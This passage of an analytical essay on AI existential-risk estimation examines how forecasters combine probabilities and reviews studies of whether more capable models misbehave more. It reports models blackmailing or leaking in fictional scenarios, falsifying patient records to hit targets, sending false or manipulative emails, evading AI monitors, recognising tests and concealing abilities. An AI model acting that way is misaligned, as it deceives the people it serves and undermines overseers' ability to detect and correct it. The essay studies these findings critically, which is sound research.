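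The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the numbers are experts' considered opinions on the same question. Its defenders cite two large comparisons in which it predicted better than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also gives weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which the arithmetic mean almost ignores. But its defenders recommend the arithmetic mean for combining models when at most one of them can be right.

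### Bates's simulation

Alex Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, drew a much more optimistic conclusion from a survey by treating the answers to different questions as independent. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund. This philanthropic fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI).

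He surveyed 42 readers of forums and a blog where AI risk is a common topic, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted his questions from Carlsmith's premises, but he assumed that AGI had arrived, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude systems that people deliberately set to do something catastrophic. Respondents answered each question assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

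| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| This grows into permanent disempowerment of roughly all humans | 57.0% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
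| Product | 18.7% |

When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall probability, their average answer was 23.2%. He then ran a simulation, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. Each draw picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, so it could combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of disempowerment. After 5,000 draws, the geometric mean of the odds gave a risk of 1.6%. About half of the draws were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more.

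The simulation correctly shows that a single low answer lowers the whole product and that no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. But the headline figure is also low partly because of how the draws were averaged. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 draws was 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

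A critic suggested testing the independence assumption by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the simulation. Bates supplied the figures.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn independently | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The two-forecaster example showed the same pattern. Drawing answers independently makes the covariance about zero, so the arithmetic mean should equal the product of the six arithmetic averages. That product is 9.74%, which is close to the simulated mean. (The averages in the survey table multiply to 18.7% because they are geometric means of odds, which the most confident answers pull upwards.) Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean by almost 80%, from below the Future Fund's 15% to above it. The geometric mean rises much less, and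 that small rise comes partly from the use of odds and partly from unanswered questions, which the simulation skips.

### Was the survey correlated enough to matter?

Bates acknowledged that his method is very sensitive to correlated answers. In reply to critics, he published a table of correlations between the six questions. He found more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment, and more positive coefficients than negative ones. He did not think the correlation was enough to change the conclusion.

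One critic objected that the table should have used the logarithms of the answers, because the model multiplies them. The objection is right, because an ordinary correlation treats the difference between 1% and 10% as smaller than the difference between 50% and 60%, even though going from 1% to 10% multiplies the product by ten and going from 50% to 60% raises it by only a fifth. The same critic worried that a few consistently optimistic people had too much influence. Bates replied that the critic had been looking at a different data set, the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. He did not recompute the correlations, but he found that ten of his own 42 respondents had given at least one answer below 10%. Five of them had given one such answer, two had given two, two had given three, and one had given four.

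These counts are stronger evidence of shared optimism than he thought. He took them as a sign of some, but too little to matter much. Of about 252 answers, 19 were low. Three people gave three or more low answers, whereas we would expect at most 0.3 people to do so if low answers were independent of one another, however unevenly they were spread over the questions.

Correlation therefore undermines some of his results much more than others. It has little effect on the 1.6% estimate, because the geometric mean barely depends on who gave which answer, but it affects the 9.65% estimate much more. Correlation mostly widens the tails of the distribution, so his figure for the share of combinations with a very high risk is probably too low. His claim that about half of the combinations fall below 3% probably changes little, because 3% is close to the middle.

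The 1.6% estimate is more sensitive to a few extreme answers. When he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, a far larger change than the rise to 2.3%.

Calling the 1.6% the risk we face is also a problem. If the draws are possible worlds, each with its own level of risk, as Bates describes them, then the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of those levels. A critic noted that 7.6% of the draws had a risk above 35%, which alone puts the mean above 2.7% (0.076 × 0.35). Bates accepted that people could reasonably disagree about which mean to use, and said that the distribution mattered more to him than any single figure.

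The two sides came closest to their real disagreement when they discussed two invented forecasters, one who gives 10% at each of six stages and one who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%. The arithmetic mean of these is 47%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 0.4%. If a computer draws the answer for each stage independently, the arithmetic mean is 2.6%. Bates preferred 0.4%, because the optimist's confidence has almost no effect on the 47%. But someone who thought that one forecaster was right about every stage, and that it was equally likely to be either of them, would have to say 47%. Someone who defended 2.6% would have to think that knowing who is right about one stage doesn't help predict who is right about the next.

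### The answers of Carlsmith's reviewers

Around ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his premises. One contributor to the dispute over multi-stage estimates converted these to log odds and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Of the 15 coefficients, 13 were positive. If the coefficients were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of two or fewer being negative would be 0.4%.

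That calculation comes with its author's warning not to trust it much. The 15 coefficients are not independent, since they all come from the same six columns of answers. The probability that chance would produce the pattern is also different from the probability that chance explains the pattern once it has been observed. The author also reasonably asks whether the matrix would have appeared in the essay if it had come out the other way.

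Another difficulty is that the author left out one anonymous reviewer and had to divide up the figures Soares gave for groups of premises. Splitting his 95% evenly over premises 2 and 3 gives about 97.5% for each, and splitting another 95% over premises 4, 5 and 6 gives about 98.3% for each. Soares therefore has very high answers in five of the six columns, which raises the ten correlation coefficients between those columns, and with so few reviewers, one person can account for much of the pattern.

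Even so, the direction is plausible, and the essay suggests a reason. A forecaster who expects abrupt jumps in AI capability has grounds to think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned system could take over quickly. A forecaster who thinks institutions are weak against commercial pressure will expect both strong incentives to build such systems and careless deployment.

### Superforecasters and the missing factor of five

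A larger panel shows how little one can infer from averages alone. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports the results alongside Carlsmith's own original figures.

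| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
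| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The 2022 column contains the medians of 21 people who worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where these forecasters could challenge one another and others could join in. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023, and the later figures are the medians of everyone's most recent forecast at that time. The 1% is the median answer to a separate question about all six premises together, not the product of the figures above it. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the product is about 0.2%.

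If every forecaster had the same rank on every premise, the median of the products would equal the product of the medians, because the same person would be in the middle each time. The gap between 0.2% and 1% therefore can't simply be read as the effect of positive correlation. The median of the products can exceed the product of the medians when different forecasters give the high answers on different premises. For example, suppose three forecasters give the negatively correlated answers (0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.1) on two premises. The median on each premise is 0.1, so the product of the medians is 0.01, but the median of the products is 0.08.

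The gap also had the opposite sign eight months earlier, when the product of the medians was 0.9% and the stated figure was 0.3%. So the gap can't be a stable measure of how forecasters handle long chains of premises.

The individual answers from 2022 provide a better test. Twenty of the 21 people gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's answers together and taking the arithmetic mean of the products gives 1.5%. This is about two thirds higher than the 0.9% from averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying the averages. Nearly all of the difference comes from one forecaster, whose answers multiply to 16%. Without that person, the two figures are 0.71% and 0.70%. The panel as a whole shows hardly any of the shared pessimism that seems clear among Bates's respondents.

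Most of the 20 forecasters gave an overall probability close to the product of their six answers, but two gave much higher ones. One stated 5% although the answers multiply to 0.007%, and the other stated 15% although they multiply to 0.4%. Forecasters were asked whether their product differed from a direct estimate of catastrophe "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true". If these two followed that wording, other routes to catastrophe can't explain the gaps, and some of their conditional probabilities were too low. Similar differences may explain part of the 1% in 2023, but Carlsmith published individual answers only from the earlier round.

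The panel also gave a 6% probability that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it loses control of AGI. The panel put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.4% for catastrophes of this kind by 2200, though the same caution about medians applies. The 1% estimate covers only the years to 2070 and concerns systems that the panel thought twice as likely as AGI to be feasible by then. The longer period could easily account for the difference, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

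Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters are more pessimistic about the first three premises and more optimistic about the last three, so their disagreement doesn't fit on a single scale from optimist to pessimist. Their medians for the first three multiply to 42%, double his 21%, but their overall estimate is a fifth of his. For this panel, the link between capability and misalignment therefore matters much less than what happens after a misaligned system is in use.

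### Shared pessimism and dependent events

Correlated answers do not show that the events are dependent. For example, forecasters who avoid numbers near 0% and 100% may give similar answers to every question because of that habit, regardless of how capability affects a system's goals.

Forecasters' answers can also have zero covariance when each forecaster thinks C and M are dependent. Suppose ten forecasters all give 0.10 for C, 0.50 for M given C, and 0.056 for M given not C. The covariance is zero because their answers are identical. But each forecaster thinks misalignment is about nine times as likely with dangerous capability as without it, and their joint probability is 0.05, about five times what it would be if C and M were independent.

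Disagreement between forecasters does create dependence in one sense. For an onlooker who can't decide between an optimist and a pessimist, C and M are dependent, because C would be evidence for the pessimist's view, which would raise the onlooker's probability of M. This dependence reflects uncertainty about whom to believe, so it would disappear if the onlooker learned which forecaster was right. It gives no reason to think that preventing C would make alignment methods sounder.

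A correlation between answers could also reflect a real common cause. Forecasters might give high probabilities for both difficult alignment and rapid takeover because they expect abrupt progress. If abrupt progress would in fact make both more likely, the events are dependent too. The correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from a shared temperament. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask each forecaster for the probability of M given C and the probability of M given not C, then compare the two. In the questionnaires described here, forecasters estimated the probability of each premise only on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so they gave the first probability but not the second.

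## Do more capable AI systems behave in more misaligned ways?

Researchers have found no consistent relationship between the capability of existing AI models and how often they misbehave. More capable models behave worse in some comparisons, better in others, and with no visible difference in the rest. These comparisons don't measure P(M given C) directly, because nobody has shown that any of the tested models could cause a catastrophe. They are still the closest thing to data on the subject, and unlike surveys they don't depend on what forecasters believe.

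### Blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios

*Safety, or Just Capability?* compares more models than the other studies. It measures capability by averaging each model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To measure misalignment, the researchers placed each model in invented situations where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Each model made 100 decisions, and its score was the share in which it did neither. A higher score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation between the two scores means that the more capable models behaved worse.

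Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation was −0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. It was +0.07 across 19 models added later, and −0.16 across all 40, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. The evidence that more capable models misbehave more was weak in the first sample and weaker in the full one.

These results don't establish that the relationship has disappeared. The interval for the change between the original and pooled correlations runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. Before collecting results for the last 13 models, the researchers predicted that the pooled correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation did fall within that range, but its interval included −0.44. The pooled figure also includes the 21 models whose result prompted the follow-up, so it isn't an independent check.

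The researchers also calculated the correlation separately for each company with at least four models. The last column of the table uses a different test, in which a model has to refuse harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In both columns, a positive number means the company's more capable models were safer.

| Company | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
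|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

These samples are very small. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so Mistral's −1.00 would occur by chance one time in 24 even if capability and safety were unrelated. But models from different companies behaved very differently even when their capability scores were almost the same. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After an adjustment for capability, differences between companies accounted for about half of the remaining variation in safety ranks, or about a third with a correction for the small sample. If that pattern held for much stronger systems, the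 dependence between C and M would vary with who built the first dangerously capable one.

The sign of the correlation also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. On the jailbreak test, the correlation between capability and safety was +0.08 for the original 21 models and +0.34 for a panel of 41, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60, so the more capable models were somewhat better at refusing. A third test, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks to carry out and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest science score, got the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the comparison. A test like this can make more capable models look less safe simply because weaker models fail at harmful tasks, as they do at other tasks.

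### Dishonest emails and falsified records

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, 13 models ran competing vending-machine businesses, usually four at a time, in simulations that each covered a year. An AI classifier labelled 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to one another as misaligned, because they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to coordinate prices. To measure capability, the researchers ranked 12 of the models by the profit each made when it ran the business alone. The correlation between this rank and the share of misaligned emails was −0.07.

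It is unclear which direction the correlation of −0.07 indicates, because the paper's plot gives the most profitable model rank 1, which would reverse the usual reading of the sign. The direction hardly matters for a value this close to zero, and the small sample is a bigger problem. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for 12 models runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

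It also isn't clear how much of the misbehaviour came from misaligned goals. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries. A second AI judge read summaries of the models' reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails and found explicit bad intent in 33, none of them in the false-claim category. The summaries can leave intent out, so 33 is a minimum. Still, a good part of the measured misbehaviour could be poor record-keeping, which is only weak evidence about M.

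Circumstances predicted misaligned emails better than capability did. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the other trader had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was short of stock.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when breaking a rule would help them hit a target. The revised version covers 12 models, most from 2026, and 40 workplace tasks. In one task, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them.

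Each task comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only stresses the target's importance, which makes 80 runs per model. A panel of AI judges scored every run from 0 to 5, counting 3 or more as an intentional violation. Violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

The first two rows of the next table compare a smaller model with a larger one, and the others compare successive versions.

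| Comparison | Violation rate, first model | Violation rate, second model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20b and 120b | 28.8% | 36.2% | +7.5 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B and Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% | −15.0 |
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Small Qwen, 3 and 3.6 | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2, 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
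| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Large Qwen, 3 and 3.6 | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

The larger gpt-oss model did worse than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model did better. If the runs are independent, the standard error of each difference is roughly 7.5 percentage points, so the gpt-oss result could easily be chance and the Qwen result is borderline. The rate rose in four of the nine pairs of successive versions and fell in five. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. Newer versions are usually more capable, but developers also change how they train them, so even a clear difference wouldn't isolate the effect of capability.

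One argument for negative dependence is that a more capable system better understands what people want. Li and colleagues partially tested this by asking each model to judge its own runs afterwards. The larger gpt-oss model recognised 90% of its violations as unethical, compared with 61% for the smaller one. For the larger and smaller Qwen3.6 models, the figures were 96% and 71%. In both families the larger model recognised a larger share of its violations, but only the larger Qwen model committed fewer, so understanding the rules did not reliably lead to following them.

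Small differences between models are also hard to interpret because the setting affects their behavior so much. In two tasks with nearly identical data and tools, the models manipulated results in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

A model with a low violation rate can still be very careless. Llama-4-Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 16.2%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. But its average severity was 1.68, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5. Even if all of Llama's violations got the maximum score of 5, its other runs averaged at least 1.0, while GPT-5.5's averaged at most 0.1. Scores below 3 include negligence, so Llama may rank well partly because the judges considered some of its mistakes unintentional.

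### Wrong goals or incoherent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that a model repeats every time, as a system with a wrong goal would, from errors that differ on each attempt. Statisticians call the first kind bias and the second variance. Suppose an agent should set a room to 20 degrees. One agent always sets it to 24, and another sets it to 16 or 24 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

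The paper defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance. Incoherence grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several settings, though not all, larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones. In those settings, the increase was in incoherent error rather than in the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

This matters because M concerns only goals. A benchmark that counts every bad outcome could show misbehaviour rising with capability even if M became less likely. But incoherence is a share of total error, so consistent error can grow even as incoherence rises. If total error goes from 10 to 20 while the incoherent share goes from 50% to 70%, consistent error rises from 5 to 6. A system that behaves erratically can also do serious harm, which an estimate limited to misaligned goals would miss.

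### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

The loss-of-control score from Huang and colleagues is meant to measure how dangerous the combination of capability and misbehaviour is, which a correlation between the two doesn't directly measure. It multiplies each model's scores for motive, capability and evasion, where higher scores mean greater risk. The researchers based it on 29 tests, which they ran on 13 models. The motive score averages five tendencies: straying beyond the task out of curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. The capability score covers autonomous work, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evasion score covers how well a model recognises monitoring and how far it conceals its behaviour or interferes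 with oversight.

To test whether the loss-of-control score predicts how models behave, the researchers ran each model through 400 simulated cases in 20 scenarios, such as an agent competing for computing resources or pursuing a hidden objective. A case counts as a failure only if the agent takes the specified harmful action and an AI monitor fails to detect it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, which means the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in average failure rates. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, so a positive relationship is well supported even though its strength is uncertain. The correlation was lower, at 0.57, for individual models in individual scenarios, where the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in failure rates.

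More capable models did not always fail more often. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attributed to a difference in evasion.

The clearest evidence of capability and misaligned motives rising together comes from three Qwen models that can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on generally improved their capability scores, especially for autonomous work, and raised their motive scores by 18% to 33% (from 0.29 to 0.39 for one model). This comparison keeps the developer and model size the same, so it avoids some of the problems of comparing models from different companies. But all three models belong to one family, and the largest increase was in the preference for AI over people, which is quite different from wanting to take power.

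The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples chosen to correct its three worst tendencies. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Adding a monitor with information about which forms of evasion the model was best at lowered the failure rate to 22%. Any relationship between capability and misbehaviour in existing models therefore depends partly on what developers choose to train and monitor.

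### Why a correlation of 0.84 doesn't make the score a probability

A correlation of 0.84 doesn't show that the loss-of-control score is calibrated, even though the score resembles a joint probability in multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1. If it were calibrated, cases with a score of 0.10 would end in failure about 10% of the time. Correlation can't test this, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose three models score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases. The correlation is 1, but every score is half the failure rate.

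The actual scores range from 0.06 to 0.17, while Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, at least 1.9 times its score. The two numbers probably differ because they measure different things. The capability score includes accuracy on exam questions, and the motive score includes how often a model gives in to a user who wrongly contradicts it. Neither is the probability of an event in the simulated cases. Making the exam questions harder could lower the score without changing the model's behaviour.

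The gap also can't establish any dependence, positive or otherwise, because the scores come from separate tests on different scales. If they were probabilities for the same set of situations, the comparison could reveal dependence, because multiplying them would be right only under independence. Suppose a model has a harmful motive in 40% of situations, the capability to act on it in 60%, and the ability to avoid detection in 50%. The product is 12%, but all three could occur together in anywhere from 0% to 40% of situations. A failure rate of 32% would then show strong positive dependence.

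The high correlation also doesn't show that multiplying the three scores works better than adding or averaging them. When the scores vary little, all of these rules tend to rank models in much the same order. Huang and colleagues multiply because they think loss of control requires all three factors, which is a reasonable causal argument, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The researchers also built each simulated scenario around one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own list, so we should expect some agreement between the simulations and the scores. Some prompts steer the agent towards the harmful act, and at least one contains an instruction to carry it out. A failure in such a case may reflect obedience more than a goal of the model's own.

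What counts as misalignment also differs across the other studies. A misaligned email can be an honest mistake about a payment, a constraint violation is supposed to be intentional, and a failure in the simulations also requires escaping a monitor. These differences can change which developers look worst. Among the three companies with several models in the commerce study, Anthropic had the highest average rate of misaligned emails, at 15%, compared with 12% for Google and 11% for OpenAI. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Anthropic's model had a violation rate of zero and Google's had a rate of 44%. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different models and the email rates vary widely within each company. But averaging the studies into one correlation would combine events that have little in common.

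### Hidden abilities and recognised tests

If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better when it is, the test understates how often it would misbehave in use. The error is likely to be larger for more capable models, which are better at recognising tests. Suppose a weak model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and never recognises a test, while a strong model misbehaves in 30% but recognises 70% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would find misbehaviour in 10% of the weak model's runs and 9% of the strong model's, and would miss the threefold difference in real use.

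Huang and colleagues asked models to tell training, testing and deployment apart and to identify monitoring in their surroundings. The models did fairly well, with an average score of 0.71. This shows that many models have the ability needed to recognise a test, but it doesn't measure how often they notice one unprompted, which is harder than recognising one when asked.

A model could also hide what it can do. The researchers compared each model's performance when it believed it was being evaluated with its performance when it had no such reason to hold back. The average score for concealing ability was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. This tendency was much weaker than the ability to recognise monitoring, and it varied a good deal between models. If misaligned models conceal their abilities more than others do, testers will underestimate their capability, and the measured correlation between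 capability and misbehaviour would be too low.

The error can also go the other way. A model that recognises a scenario as fiction might blackmail a character because nobody would be hurt. If more capable models recognise fiction more often, they would look more misaligned than they are. The tests described here can't distinguish between these possibilities. Recognition is more likely to hide misbehaviour when the model has something to lose from being caught, for instance when a bad result would stop its release.

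### Models that outsiders never test

The studies compare models that outside researchers can use, and developers decide which models those are. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Comparisons of released models therefore omit a model that is probably very capable and visibly misbehaves.

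Decisions about which models to release can reverse the correlation between capability and misalignment. Suppose developers build 50 strong models, of which 25 (50%) are misaligned, and 50 weak ones, of which 10 (20%) are misaligned. Tests expose 20 of the misaligned strong models, so developers hold those back and release everything else. Now 5 of the 30 released strong models are misaligned (17%), compared with 10 of the 50 weak ones (20%). Someone who saw only the released models would conclude that stronger models are slightly less likely to be misaligned.

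Leaving out one model can noticeably change the correlation in a small sample. If capability and misbehaviour are uncorrelated across 12 models, adding a thirteenth that ranks first on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.21. Adding a model that was both the most capable and the least safe to the 40 in *Safety, or Just Capability?* would move the correlation between capability and safety from −0.16 to −0.22.

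Leaving out shelved models is partly justified when estimating P(M given C), because C requires that someone uses the system. If developers reliably held back misaligned models, misalignment would be less common among the systems in use. But developers can use unreleased models internally, where outside researchers can't test them, and safety tests can miss misalignment. A correlation among released models therefore reflects both how capability affects a model's goals and which models developers choose to release. It could change quickly if competition made developers less willing to hold models back.

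### From today's models to catastrophic ones

Even a perfectly measured correlation would describe only the models in the sample. The joint probability of C and M depends on much more capable systems, so a forecaster who used these results in a threshold model would be extrapolating to the tail of the distribution, where tail dependence matters and there are no observations.

The correlations haven't carried over well from one set of existing models to the next. In the audit, two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a strong trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. The first result may have been chance, since a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The shift from −0.44 in the first 21 models to +0.07 in the 19 added later may also be chance, but it is a reason to have little confidence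 that the first figure will hold for systems several generations ahead.

Misbehaviour might also change abruptly with capability. A misaligned model that can't yet get away with a harmful act may have no reason to attempt it, so its record could look the same as an aligned model's. Once it is capable enough to succeed, its behaviour could change even though its goals have not. Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with this but don't show that it will happen. Most of the models they tested recognised monitoring well, but the average score for interfering with it was only 0.21. Good alignment training, a lack of skill or a lack of opportunity could each explain the low score, but only good alignment training gives a reason to expect it to stay low as models improve.

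## What do risk analysts assume when they cannot measure dependence?

Reactor engineers, lenders and environmental regulators have had to estimate the probability of joint failures they had seldom or never observed. Some used a rule to choose a value between independence and full dependence, some fitted a single correlation, and some used the whole range of possible values in their calculations. AI risk modelers now borrow from each of these approaches.

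### The midpoint rule in reactor safety

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Reactors have backup systems, so much of the risk comes from several parts failing for related reasons. An appendix covers these "common mode failures" and ways to bound their probability.

*Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) gives the example of an operator who tests the valves of three pumps one after another during the same monthly procedure and leaves them all closed. If a very small coolant leak follows and nobody intervenes, the probability of a core melt is 1.

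The study's rule for such cases starts with two values. The lower is the independence value, and the upper is the smaller of the marginal probabilities, which assumes full coupling. When the analysts judged the failures to be loosely coupled, they took the geometric mean of the two. For C and M this gives

P(C and M) = √(c × m × min(c, m)).

Suppose the chance of leaving any one pump's valves closed is one in a thousand. The chance of leaving all three pumps' valves closed is one in a billion if the errors are independent, and one in a thousand if they are fully coupled. The geometric mean of these two probabilities is one in a million.

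For (0.52, 0.40), the rule gives a joint probability of √(0.208 × 0.40) = 0.288, so P(M given C) is 0.55. The Gaussian copula gives the same joint probability at a latent correlation of 0.5, and the two methods also agree at (0.10, 0.10), where both give 0.032. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming a moderate positive correlation without estimating it.

The rule also assumes that the dependence is not negative, because its lower value is c × m rather than the lower Fréchet bound. Using the Fréchet bound would make the rule useless for most pairs, since that bound is often 0 and the geometric mean of 0 and any other number is 0.

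### What the Lewis review objected to

The study justified using the geometric mean by assuming that the joint probability has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. If the two values lie symmetrically in the lower and upper tails of that distribution, their geometric mean is its median. But no data supported the choice of a lognormal distribution.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis objected, according to Samanta and Mitra, that the geometric mean is arbitrary and that the lower value is absurdly low in many situations. The estimate depends equally on the lower and upper values, so it increasingly understates the risk as individual failures become rarer or as backup systems are added. For five systems that each have a 5% chance of being misaligned, the geometric mean gives a 0.0125% chance that all five are misaligned. That is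 about a thirteenth of the figure from a Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.5, and less than an eightieth of the figure from a Clayton copula with the same rank correlation as the Gaussian one.

The study required less accuracy than ordinary reliability engineering. Its volume on data, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), accepts results accurate to about an order of magnitude. For two equally likely failures with no negative dependence, the geometric mean meets that standard if each has a probability of at least 0.01, because it is then within a factor of ten of the true value. If each has a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean can be wrong by a factor of 32.

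Samanta and Mitra tried to improve on the rule by fitting several standard distributions to the same two values, which they treated as the 5% and 95% points. They used the spread between the resulting medians as a measure of model uncertainty. They quote the Lewis review's view that most models "will not give wildly different answers", and that using one is justified if the analyst also reports the uncertainty. But the models can differ widely when failures are rare. For two failures that each have a probability of 0.001, the normal distribution has a median of 0.0005, which is 16 times the lognormal median of 0.00003. Both distributions also give a 5% chance that the joint probability exceeds the upper Fréchet bound, which it cannot do.

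Even someone who accepts the lognormal distribution has to choose between its median and its mean. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected harm, and in this example it is nine times the median.

### The beta factor

Engineers at Gulf General Atomics, assessing gas-cooled reactors, assumed instead that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called beta, came from causes that would also disable its backup. If beta is 0.1 and failures are rare, the backup fails in about one tenth of the cases where the first component does. Unlike with the geometric mean, this fraction hardly changes as failures become rarer.

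Analysts can estimate beta from operating records. Samanta and Mitra report that Fleming and Raabe did this for six types of component and found values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. Fleming and Raabe took the narrow range as a sign that beta might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of common cause failures. Other specialists disagreed, and Samanta and Mitra argue that the stability of beta for hardware doesn't justify using it for human error. A hardware fault in any of three components can spread to the other two. An operator who works on three components in order can carry a mistake from the first to the third, but a mistake on the third can't affect work already done on the first.

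A similar objection would apply to using a beta of 0.1 for AI safeguards. That figure reflects how reactor components share designs, maintenance and surroundings, and several copies of one AI model may have far more in common than two pumps do.

Samanta and Mitra also found that making each failure less likely may often be better than reducing the dependence between failures. The Fréchet bounds show why this can work. Halving m from 0.40 to 0.20 while c stays at 0.52 lowers the highest possible joint probability to 0.20, which is below the 0.208 obtained under independence with the original m.

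### Five grades of dependence between human errors

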